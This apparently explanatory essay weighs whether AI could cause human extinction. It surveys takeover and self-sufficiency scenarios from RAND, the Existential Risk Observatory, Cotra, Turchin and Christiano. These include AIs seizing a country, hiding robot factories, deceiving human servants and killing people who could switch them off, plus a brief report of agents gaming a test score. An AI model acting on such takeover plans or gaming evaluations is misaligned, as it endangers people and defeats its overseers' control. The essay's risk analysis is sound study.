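A month after RAND published its report, the Existential Risk Observatory replied on LessWrong with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Observatory objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It also described the researchers' attempt to predict what something vastly smarter than them would do as "not exactly a confidence-inspiring methodology".

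Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about AI, suggests that people may not be able to predict how an AI would wipe them out. In *Doomsday tech*, published by Prothom Alo, he told the news agency AFP that chimpanzees asked how humans could wipe them out "probably wouldn't be able to give you all the right answers". His example of an unexpected method was removing the oxygen from the atmosphere.

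Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* calls this kind of argument an annoying catch-22, because only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do. The article ranks five extinction scenarios and puts "We'll never know" last, as the vaguest and least probable. In the comments on the Observatory's post, one reader wanted a concrete example. Another argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious first step was to name a strategy RAND had missed. The demand is slightly unfair, since the argument is that people may be unable to name one. But Khlaaf's objection applies fully to a weapon that nobody can describe, because no evidence could count against it.

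An unknown weapon would still have to find people wherever they were or make the whole planet uninhabitable. Finding everyone would take a great deal of searching and travelling, and changing a planet usually requires a lot of material. The atmosphere, for example, contains roughly a million billion tonnes of oxygen, several million times the mass of the gases in RAND's heating case. An AI might discover a shortcut. Nobody in 1900 would have listed the atomic bomb among the ways to destroy a city, and any estimate from that year of how much explosive was needed would have been badly wrong. But building the first bombs still took mines, enormous factories and more than 100,000 workers.

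A weapon that copies itself could start much smaller, because it takes its material from its surroundings, as pathogens do. Vermeer mentions people who expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules). If such machines could copy themselves outdoors, an AI might need only one laboratory to begin with. Nobody has built self-copying machines like these or shown that they are impossible, so the Observatory is right that RAND's three cases can't establish a general limit. But it has given much less reason to think that an AI could kill everyone without either substantial physical means or something that would build up those means by itself.

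### An AI that already governs

The Observatory thinks RAND made a worse mistake in asking how an AI could kill everyone directly. Conquerors seldom kill all the inhabitants of a country. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. The Observatory calculates that about 0.01% of the population had to die for the country to lose control. It argues that an AI could take control in the same way, perhaps with the help of propaganda or of people it hired with stolen money. Once in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

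The figure of 0.01% understates what conquest requires. The bombing came after several days of fighting, when a German army was already in the country and more bombers could follow. The Dutch surrendered after so few deaths because of what the army and the bombers could do next. An AI with nothing comparable would have to find another way to make its threats believable.

One commenter accused the Observatory of changing the terms of its argument, since losing control of AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The reply was that a ruler can order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. It added that, in past genocides, rulers who controlled the population needed only low technology to kill, and that an AI would not need to hurry because it might have billions of years.

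The commenter is right about the weapons, but control would change several of RAND's other conditions. An AI that governed would already have the factories. It would also need much less secrecy, because people who discovered the plan could do little about it. Secrecy matters a great deal in the heating case, which RAND considers very difficult partly because the attacker would have to avoid detection. A government that owned the chemical plants and the monitoring stations could continue even if people found out.

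An AI that ruled the world might not have to kill anyone to cause extinction if it could keep births below deaths everywhere for long enough.

Past genocides are a poor guide to the last stages of killing every human, because their perpetrators were human and mostly expected to live. Suppose an AI ordered half of humanity to kill the other half, then repeated the order to the survivors. It would have to give the order about 33 times to reduce 8.3 billion people to one, and long before the last time, everyone would understand what the next order was going to be. People obey a tyrant partly because they think obedience will make them safer, and that reason disappears once obedience means certain death. Refusal might or might not prevent a takeover, but it would be a much more serious obstacle to killing everyone. An AI with only human servants could begin an extermination but would have great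 difficulty finishing it, unless it deceived them to the end or used a method that no longer needed them.

The Observatory also argues that RAND overestimated the need for robots, because an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work. One of its critics in the comments partly agreed and thought drones might already be good enough. The Observatory's point is fair for the early stages of an attack, though RAND, as quoted in The Sociable, had allowed for human assistance. It doesn't apply to the later stages, when the people an AI might hire would be dead or hiding.

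RAND found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear war, left the question of pathogens open and called the heating of the planet a real threat. The Observatory's reply also simplifies these findings, saying that RAND judged extinction highly unlikely in all three cases. The Observatory admits that its own account is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it.

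One commenter suggested asking sceptics roughly how many people an AI could kill at most. The commenter thinks that anyone who answers "none" is not ready for a reasonable debate, and that any other number gets people thinking about details. It is a good question, but a sceptic could answer "eight billion" and still deny that AI could cause extinction, because 300 million people would survive.

### Whether anyone has to intend it

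RAND concluded that none of its three cases would plausibly end in extinction "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". The actor could be a person using an AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, disagrees that intent is necessary. In a passage quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), it expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

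*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible disasters by who, if anyone, intends to kill every human. Its five categories are, in order, omnicide that nobody intends, and omnicide intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by AI itself. A case that fits several categories goes into the first of them. The categories cover every case, because either someone intended the killing or nobody did, but they don't show whether any particular method would work.

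Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans, a lower bar than extinction. They illustrate each category with a short story, and most of the stories meet only the lower bar. In the story where nobody intends harm, "most remaining humans" die. A war between states kills almost everyone, a company's attack kills most people, and a terrorist plot kills "most or all". The machines set out to exterminate all the remaining humans only in the story about AI's own intentions, after building a robot economy that no longer needs people. That economy meets RAND's most demanding physical requirement before the final killing starts.

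Critch and Tsimerman also use "intentional" more broadly than RAND does. They borrow a rule from criminal law that someone who sets out to murder one person and kills many others in the process has murdered them all. If a government means to destroy an enemy's army and the war kills nearly everyone, the omnicide counts as intentional. In their example of a war between states, governments program their red lines into fleets of automated drones, one violation sets off the next, and the machines keep fighting while people die out. In their example of omnicide by an institution, a robotics company releases a disease and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. Neither example meets RAND's standard, because nobody in them is trying to cause human extinction.

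This makes the disagreement smaller than it appears. A war or a blackmail attempt that goes wrong could conceivably kill almost everyone, which is all that Critch and Tsimerman require. RAND's claim concerns the survivors. Killing the last few thousand people usually takes an effort that only someone who wants them dead would make. Countries fighting over a border have no reason to send drones to a fishing village on the other side of the world, and a company that wants to bargain needs someone alive to bargain with.

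The unintended case avoids this problem because it is much larger. Critch and Tsimerman's story begins as gradual disempowerment, with robots becoming the main producers and consumers in the economy. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farms because they are more profitable. Pollution that doesn't affect machines gets worse, and most of the remaining people starve. Machines deliberately kill some violent protesters "as pests", but the story arguably still counts as unintentional because hunger and other side effects cause most of the deaths.

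A machine economy could conceivably kill every human without meaning to, since humans have wiped out many species that way. Most of those species lived on a single island or depended on one kind of habitat. People are more like rats, which live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and have survived centuries of deliberate poisoning. To starve every human by accident, a machine economy would have to take over or poison nearly all the land and coast where anyone could find food. This would require far more machinery than a deliberate search for survivors, because the machines would have to reach them without looking for them.

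RAND argued that extinction by heating must be deliberate because anyone producing so much of these gases would have to hide it. That reasoning also depends on people still being able to defend themselves. If people had already lost all influence over industry, machines would have no need to hide the gases and might release them as waste, just as factories have released many harmful things that their owners did not care about. An AI could be indifferent to the harm if it did not depend on human workers, but one that did would have a strong reason to stop before it killed them. Unintended extinction therefore seems to require more physical independence from people than deliberate extinction does.

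Some people might want everyone dead, and Critch and Tsimerman suggest several motives, including revenge for past atrocities, the wish to end suffering and the hope that AI will make a better successor to humanity. Such a group would already have the goal and could do the physical work itself, so it would need AI mainly for knowledge and planning. In an example from their taxonomy, the group rehearses its attack in a simulated world until it has removed the points at which the plan could fail. A simulation could help with the parts of an attack that the group understands well, but it would leave out people the group didn't know about, such as a family that had fled to an unmapped valley. The attackers would also have to stay alive long enough to look for survivors, or leave the search to machines.

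### Routes open to present AI

In *Could AI really kill us all? Your questions, answered* (Huckins and Heaven, 2026), MIT Technology Review's AI reporter Grace Huckins and senior AI editor Will Douglas Heaven both say that AI could well kill some people. Huckins points out that drones with AI have already killed people in Ukraine, and expects AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals to do the same before long. Heaven mentions attacks on critical infrastructure by swarms of AI agents, and thinks an AI-designed pathogen or an economic collapse is possible but unlikely.

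Huckins and Heaven disagree about extinction. Huckins calls it unlikely but takes it seriously, because the people who warn of it have been uncomfortably accurate about AI's capabilities and about how hard it is to make AI behave as people want. Heaven rejects the idea. In Halk TV's Turkish translation, *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, he adds that the frightening stories have no connection with what the technology can do or where it is heading. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports only that one contributor sees no realistic pathway grounded in present-day capabilities, which is a weaker claim and much easier to defend.

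If RAND's list is roughly right, present AI acting alone lacks at least one requirement for most routes, because its computers would stop without human maintenance. It is also nowhere near controlling the world's chemical plants or a robot workforce that could search for survivors. Russell, who is far more worried than Heaven, told AFP that existential fears are not about current systems. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers a decade, so the lack of a route today doesn't refute it.

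Heaven's claim about where the technology is heading needs an argument about robots, automated laboratories and industry, but he doesn't give one in the published answers. Huckins's argument has the same gap. The warnings that have come true are about what AI systems can do and how they behave, mostly on computers. They are a good reason to listen to the people who gave them about software, but weaker evidence about how fast machines will learn to mine copper or repair a power line.

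Huckins gives two reasons why an AI might kill people. It might decide to remove them because they could switch it off before it reached its goal, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for the sake of a test score. Or it might obey someone's order to kill. Huckins asks readers to imagine Aum Shinrikyo, the doomsday cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, with a tool for making a pathogen deadlier than Ebola and more contagious than measles. Russell likewise thinks that over the next year or two the risk from human misuse, such as a terrorist attack, is higher than the risk from AI acting on its own. A cult with such a tool could kill an enormous number of people without robots or a self-sufficient AI. But to kill everyone, it would also have to kill the people the pathogen didn't infect.

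## AI systems that could survive without people

An AI that killed everyone would stop running unless it could maintain the data centres and power equipment it depends on. Without people, data centres would keep running for a while. Gas would reach some power stations until a compressor failed, and solar panels would keep working until the grid collapsed. Backup generators would then run until they were out of fuel.

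*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) considers a population of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Cotra calls this population self-sufficient if, after the sudden death of every human, the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", meaning until they come close to hard physical limits.

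The definition depends on what companies have built as well as what AI can do. If an AI could run a power station but the owners still employed people to run it, the AI would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra sees this as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip-makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, and thinks anyone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future.

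### From power stations to quartz mines

The AIs would need electricity within hours and repairs within days or weeks. Pumps leak, fans seize up and storms bring down power lines, so robots would have to inspect and repair the grid and the data centres, using tools and spare parts. Chips last for years, so the AIs would have some time before they had to make new ones.

Replacing the chips would be much harder than keeping the power on. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra traces chip production back to mines that produce exceptionally pure quartz. Robots would have to mine the quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. They would also have to build power stations and buildings for the new chips. Each step depends on other industries. A lithography machine, for example, contains lenses and lasers, and the machines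 that make those parts have to be built too.

The robots would wear out too, so some would have to repair the others and build replacements. Techno-Science points out that robots contain chips, so the robots that run a chip plant depend on the plant's output. A machine economy could keep itself running as long as it had enough working robots and spare chips to fix whatever broke. If it ran short of both at once, it might never recover.

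Cotra's definition requires an AI population to grow as well as maintain itself. At first the AIs could make more copies by rewriting themselves to need less computing power, but eventually they would need more hardware. Over a long period they would also have to find new materials as the old ones ran out, and cope with the heat and pollution from their factories. She thinks this would take science far beyond anything people know now. An AI population that outlived humanity by 50 years by keeping a fixed number of data centres running would fail her test.

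### Whether an AI would have to wait

Cotra argues that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". Until then, an AI acting to keep itself running might deceive people, rule them or kill a great many of them, but it would have to leave enough alive to maintain its machines. RAND made a similar ability to survive without people one of its four requirements for extinction.

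The argument assumes that the AI wants to keep running. There is good reason to expect this of an AI with an open-ended goal, such as earning as much money as possible, because it can't earn any once it is switched off. But some goals can be completed. If a doomsday cult ordered an AI to kill everyone and the AI fully adopted that aim, shutting down a week after everyone had died would not count as a failure. Alexey Turchin makes the same exception in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, where he writes that an AI could kill everybody and itself without robots.

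An AI that did want to survive could also misjudge whether it still needed people. Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere, AIs do most of the research, and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable. An AI that wrongly concluded they were might kill everyone and only later fail itself. For example, it might discover a year afterward that a chip plant had relied on a technician to clean a particular nozzle every week.

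An AI would need to be self-sufficient to replace people, but not strictly to drive them extinct. A cautious AI with long-term plans would still want to be self-sufficient before causing extinction, and most of the AIs that people worry about have long-term plans.

Cotra doesn't recommend waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions, since AIs could take power while still relying on people for physical work. She finds the concept of self-sufficiency useful partly because a current model that tried to take over would probably try to become less dependent on people, and investigators could watch for that. An agent that tried to get control of a robot factory for no reason its owner could explain would be a fairly clear sign of such an attempt.

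### Robots instead of nanotechnology

Turchin's post predates Cotra's and responds to a different problem. In the best-known accounts of AI killing everyone, a superintelligent AI invents nanotechnology. Many people think that both superintelligence and nanotechnology are improbable, so they dismiss the danger as well. Turchin explains that nanotechnology is convenient for the story because the AI could build it within weeks, hide it until the final attack, kill everyone at once and then run on it without power stations.

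Turchin imagines an AI that gains control of one country through people it controls, then builds a robot economy there before attacking everyone else. The robots include humanoids, mainly because the country's existing machines have seats, pedals and handles made for human bodies. Chip plants are the main difficulty. The robot economy has to become comparable in size to the whole world economy, which Turchin suggests may take around a year.

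Without nanotechnology, the AI would lose most of its secrecy. Turchin proposes putting the factories underground, which would rule out solar power, and concedes that they could be hard to hide. A hidden economy the size of the world's would need enormous amounts of ore, fuel and cooling water, and satellites would detect the lorries and the waste heat. Other countries could bomb the factories while the AI still depended on them.

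Turchin and Cotra agree that an AI would need its own industry to outlive humanity. Turchin shows that the idea doesn't depend on exotic technology. But if the industry consists of ordinary robots and factories, sceptics can ask how many robots it would take, how long they would last and who would build them.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in January that it might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

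Cotra and Lee are closer on how many people AI depends on today. Lee didn't object to Cotra's guess of tens of millions. He had earlier guessed that an AI directing a whole society through earpieces would also need tens of millions of workers, though he later said he didn't know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Nobody seems to have counted, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and record which jobs people do and which machines do. The count would depend on whether it included the farmers, dentists and bus drivers who serve a chip plant's engineers. Robots doing the engineers' jobs wouldn't need those services.

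Lee's caution comes from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's small robots deliver lunches around a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee can't identify any big breakthrough they needed. He suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back. He expects humanoids to spread slowly too. Once somebody has a prototype that can do what a person does, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

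Cotra, like Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. She also expects companies to automate physical work and office work at the same time. Her forecast depends on AI becoming much more intelligent in general, so that a robot facing an unfamiliar job could read the textbook, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

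### Humanoid robots in 2026

There are now tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though counts differ. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics, which excluded consumer and military robots, counted about 7,000 sold that year (TechCentral.ie, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*, 2026).

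The counts for 2026 differ even more. Counterpoint Research (2026) put worldwide humanoid shipments in the first half of the year at just over 22,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites a Chinese industry group that counted more than 40,000 from China alone but did not disclose its method. Even one company can have several totals. In 2025, Unitree, one of the two largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold.

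Few of these humanoid robots do work that would keep an AI running. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, performances, research or collecting training data, while manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%. By the end of September, it had counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped, and most of the recent growth came from places such as shops and theme parks, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). One Chinese theme park operator expects to have about 1,000 by the end of the year. Factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids could work there.

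News about industrial robots can make humanoids seem more advanced than they are. Toyota estimates that it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028. Most would be conventional industrial equipment, some of it replacing old machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). But Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak* describes all of them as humanoid.

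Conventional robots also matter for self-sufficiency. Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 of them in 2024. An arm that welds car doors doesn't need to walk, but someone has to bring it the doors and repair it. Lee therefore regards humanoids as an early warning sign. If robotics advances rapidly but companies buy few humanoids, he would take that as evidence that people still do the awkward jobs between automated steps.

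### How many robots, and how long they last

Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year, and that no robot is ever retired. The total after *n* years is 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1), which is about 10 million after ten years and passes 100 million during the fourteenth year.

But robots wear out. The table shows how many would still be working over time if each lasted for a fixed period and nobody could repair it.

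| Working life of a robot | Working after 10 years | Fleet passes 100 million in | Robots built in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 10.2 million | Year 14 | 82 million |
| 5 years | 9.9 million | Year 14 | 82 million |
| 1 year | 5.1 million | Year 15 | 164 million |
| 1 week | About 98,000 | Year 20 | 5.2 billion |

If robots last five years, the fleet reaches 100 million almost as soon as it would if they never wore out, because most robots in a fleet that doubles every year are new. Even a one-year life delays this by only a year. A one-week life would be disastrous, because factories would have to build more than five billion robots a year to keep 100 million working. Lee gives the example of an uneconomic robot that has to return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out.

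Durability matters much more once growth stops. If output levelled off at the tenth year's rate of 5.1 million robots a year, a fleet of robots that lasted ten years would eventually reach about 51 million, while a fleet of robots that lasted one year would never exceed 5.1 million. This would soon affect an AI population that had lost its human workers, because any interruption to production would start to shrink the fleet needed to restore it.

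Repair would help, but it takes labour. If a robot needs an hour of another robot's time for every ten hours it works, about a tenth of the work goes on repairs, which is tolerable. If it needs more than ten hours of repair for the same ten hours of work, the fleet can't keep itself going. A human body, as Lee points out, can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in all sorts of conditions, and it heals small cuts by itself.

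The actual starting point is already higher than 10,000. Counterpoint Research expects robot shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. If output doubled every year from there and the robots kept working, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, at the end of Cotra's ten years. Annual doubling is close to what market analysts expect for the next few years. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95% a year and more than 510,000 shipments by 2030, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million for that year.

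Denain and Rivière warn against reading much into the early growth in humanoid robot production, which had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for buyers who wanted robots for research or publicity. They identify precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb, as the parts most likely to run out. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry uses any. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West.

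They then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. Three years later, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. These estimates assume ordinary human managers and no help from the robots. Cotra's timetable therefore looks possible in terms of how many robots could be built, provided that they become good enough early in the ten years. Lee's main doubt is whether they will, and production figures for robots used for dancing don't resolve it.

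### Hands that can do the work

Robots can dance and run, which Lee attributes to physics, but they struggle to pick things up without crushing them. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can adjust its grip before an egg breaks or a screw slips. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, summarised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that nobody has sensors good enough even to record what a skilled hand feels, so robots can't learn it from data. She also gave a common reply, that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars add lasers and radar to their cameras.

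Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks that people overestimate how capable robot hands need to be. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are cable-operated and have two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Binder infers that skilled control matters more than the gripper. Machines could also use tools fixed directly to their arms instead of holding a drill made for human fingers.

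The hook shows that a clever mind can do a lot with a crude hand, but its user also had eyes, a shoulder full of nerves and years of practice. The operators of the remote arms worked in places prepared for them, while a robot fixing a flooded substation might not. Lee's doubts are more about bodies than about control. He said he wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he sees no robot close to matching a human body's dexterity, endurance and low repair costs.

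Robot hands are improving. The robot-maker AgiBot has introduced one with touch sensing over its whole surface, and its spin-off AgiLink has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. AgiLink's chief executive, whose company sells the hands, says they are at a tipping point for widespread use. Better hands also need more parts. Denain and Rivière note that the current version of Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and a general move to similar hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more.

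Even Lee thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. AI might then become self-sufficient sooner than progress on robot hands would suggest, but somebody would first have to refit many existing machines.

### What chip workers know and nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. They use this tacit knowledge every day without having written it down, and some might struggle to explain it.

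Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge before any disaster, because they will profit from automating the work, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out much of what was missing. Demand for AI chips already strains TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, so she expects strong pressure to automate new plants. Lee is less sure, because the routine jobs in these plants are probably automated already and the people who remain are there to handle problems.

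Toyota offers a small example of robots learning from experienced workers. Ekonomim reports that employees wear devices shaped like the fingers of ELEY, a wheeled robot with two-fingered arms, and repeat a task until the robot can copy it. In one test, ELEY practised folding a T-shirt 1,500 times in two weeks, after which it made almost no mistakes. The company has about 18,000 master craftspeople and wants robots to pass on some of these workers' knowledge.

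This supports Cotra on movements. It is weaker evidence about a chip plant, where a wafer can take months to pass through hundreds of steps and a mistake may show up only at the end. However quickly an AI thought, it couldn't run 1,500 such trials one after another in two weeks. It could run many at once, and it could learn from the plant's records while people were still there. The danger to the AI would be a fault so rare that it had not occurred in that time.

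### The last few per cent of each job

Lee argues that most factories don't need a humanoid robot, because a simpler machine can do 90% of the task if a person sets a box of parts beside it. Owners will automate 95% or 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. Automating the last 1% then saves them little, especially if that work involves climbing a telephone pole or crawling under a floor to join a cable.

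Binder replies that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. He expects that AI will be able to do the remaining task by then.

His arithmetic works for estimating growth while people are alive, but not for judging whether an AI could survive without them. An economy that has automated 19 tasks out of 20 can be 20 times as large as ours and still stop soon after the last person dies, if the twentieth task is replacing seals in power stations. To be self-sufficient, an AI must automate every essential task, including those that are unprofitable to automate.

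AI systems surviving without people could drop many other tasks. Robots don't need restaurants, schools or most of medicine, and they could close a mine that was hard to automate if they had another source of the metal. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover the remaining odd jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. If that happens, the last 1% could disappear quite suddenly, but it could last for decades if companies keep buying specialised machines.

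### How fast a machine economy could grow

Once robots can build robots, they can also build factories that make more robots. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how this could develop. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would take over all physical labour, and eventually nanotechnology would replace the robots. Davidson and Hadshar think the amount of physical labour could ultimately double in days.

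Binder estimates how fast the robot economy could grow without any new technology. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each industry owns. From these figures he calculates how fast the economy could grow if all its output went into expanding it. With US production methods from 2017, it would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included.

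Economies grow much more slowly today because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and because a new factory is useless without workers. If the workers were robots, factories could produce them too. Binder finds that the robots and chips would be a small part of the total, so even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly change the growth rate. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

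The start would be slower because there are few robots now and few machines for making them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Turchin's figure of one year therefore looks much too short. A country with a tenth of the world's industry would have to double it more than three times to match the whole world economy, which would take over three years even if robots already ran everything and nobody interfered.

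Binder assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work. He argues that it could then do physical work too, because some remote jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning, and because he thinks robot hardware is good enough. Lee disagrees about the hardware, and the growth figures don't help decide who is right. Lee could accept the whole growth calculation and still keep his median of 50 years, because most of the delay he expects comes before robots are good enough for the calculation to apply. But if robots did become good enough, there might be only a few years between the first useful ones and an industry that could run without human workers.

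### Living and microscopic machines

An AI might avoid the need for robot parts such as elbows and reducers by inventing a different kind of machine. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in a biology laboratory to produce small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She writes in her January post that the AIs' programs might eventually run inside microscopic machines like bacteria, which would copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

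Organisms show that fast self-replication is possible. A population of fruit flies can double its weight in one to three days without a mine or supply chain. But an AI needs computing hardware as well as a way to do physical work, and there is no known way to run a large language model on fruit flies. Turchin raises a similar objection to engineered organisms, arguing that an AI's computations can't move into living tissue. Such organisms might dig, build and repair, but the AI would still need a chip plant.

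Lee doesn't rule this route out but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He compares it to flight. Aeroplanes are in some ways far more advanced than birds, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra is less willing to call the route unlikely, because she expects that AIs far more intelligent than people would discover new technology much faster.

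This disagreement is harder to resolve than the one about robots. Anyone can count humanoids or measure how long their motors last, but a laboratory breakthrough might come without any change in those figures. It would also leave less evidence than Turchin's underground factories.

### Whether a machine economy could survive a solar storm

Techno-Science argues that a large solar storm could shut down even a complete machine economy. The 1859 storm known as the Carrington Event disrupted telegraphs around the world, and one of that size today could bring down power grids and damage electronics. If every machine stopped at once, no robot would be left to restart them, whereas people could still grow food, make tools and slowly rebuild. An AI might therefore keep humans alive as insurance against such a shutdown.

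Techno-Science puts the chance of an extreme geomagnetic storm at between 3% and 10.3% in a decade and concludes that a worldwide blackout is almost certain over several centuries. *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) is the source of the two percentages, which differ because each comes from fitting a different statistical curve to past storms. One curve gives 10.3%, with a plausible range from 0.9% to 18.7%, and the other gives 3.0%, with a range from 0.6% to 9.0%. Riley and Love add that both estimates may be upper limits if the Sun is entering a quieter period.

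A rate of 10.3% a decade implies about a 96% chance of at least one such storm in 300 years, while a rate of 3% implies about 60%. The 10.3% estimate uses a power law, a curve that makes very large events relatively common. Open Philanthropy had criticised Riley's earlier estimate of 12% a decade, mainly for assuming such a curve from the start. A 2020 study led by Sandra Chapman used records from 14 solar cycles and estimated 0.7% a year, or about 7% a decade, according to EarthSky.

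These estimates are for how often a storm will come, not how often one will cause a worldwide blackout. In 1989 a smaller storm knocked out Québec's grid within 90 seconds, according to PreventionWeb's *The chance of storms just doubled*, but grids elsewhere kept running. The harm to the worst-hit places could be greater than engineers have assumed. *Are we underestimating the threat of solar storms?* (Mathewson, 2026) reports new evidence that currents in the upper atmosphere keep rising as the solar wind strengthens, without the upper limit that earlier measurements had suggested.

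Cotra includes geomagnetic storms among the dangers that a self-sufficient AI would have to prepare for. On the ground, these storms cause dangerous currents to build up along very long conductors such as transmission lines. An unplugged robot is much too small to pick them up in the same way. A machine economy could keep some charged robots unplugged, store spare transformers and maintain a few power stations that can start without outside electricity, as grid operators already do. An AI able to run a chip industry could presumably stockpile the robots and transformers it needed.

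A better reason for an AI to keep people is that they could help it recover from failures it didn't foresee. An AI can't store spare parts for a fault it hasn't anticipated, and humans have recovered from many disasters they didn't expect. But people would be useful for this only if they still knew how to rebuild a power grid and were willing to do it for the AI, and the AI would need far fewer than eight billion of them.

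## The physical steps in published scenarios

Anyone who describes an AI catastrophe from beginning to end has to decide who does the physical work. Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith have each described how people could permanently lose power to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors have written a story in which everyone dies, and so have Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. All of them assume working data centres and power stations. They differ on what else must physically happen before the catastrophe becomes possible and whether robots have to do it.

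### Losing power without a war

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers humanity. In the first part, AI makes institutions much better at hitting measurable targets, and the targets gradually diverge from what people wanted. For example, a police force that has to reduce reported crime may find it easier to suppress complaints than to prevent burglaries. Investors own ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have some influence. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but their attempts at reform are badly aimed, and any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

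Gradual disempowerment, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", requires no new physical step. Police officers, factories and armies keep doing the physical work, while AI makes more and more of the decisions behind it. A police force needs only a database and some obedient staff to hide burglaries, for example.

The second part is more sudden. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it towards whatever scores well. Christiano argues that this could produce systems that seek influence, because scoring well would help such a system gain it. These systems would make themselves useful for as long as doing so served that goal. Eventually people would depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if much of it failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack would then cause a few failures, which would cause others, leaving people with AI systems that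 they probably couldn't get rid of.

That scenario is a takeover, and the physical step it requires is for machines to stop doing what people tell them. The AI doesn't have to build these machines, because by then people have automated their police, ministries and armies. In a bloodless version, military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. They panic and order a response, which fails for the same reason.

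Carl Shulman, who has long written about AI risk, objected in the comments that this wording misled readers into thinking the story had no robot armies. The news site Vox had summarised the story as a future of human irrelevance, with machines that are good at persuading people. Shulman argued that any effective army would be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with people would have more force than even a united humanity could overcome.

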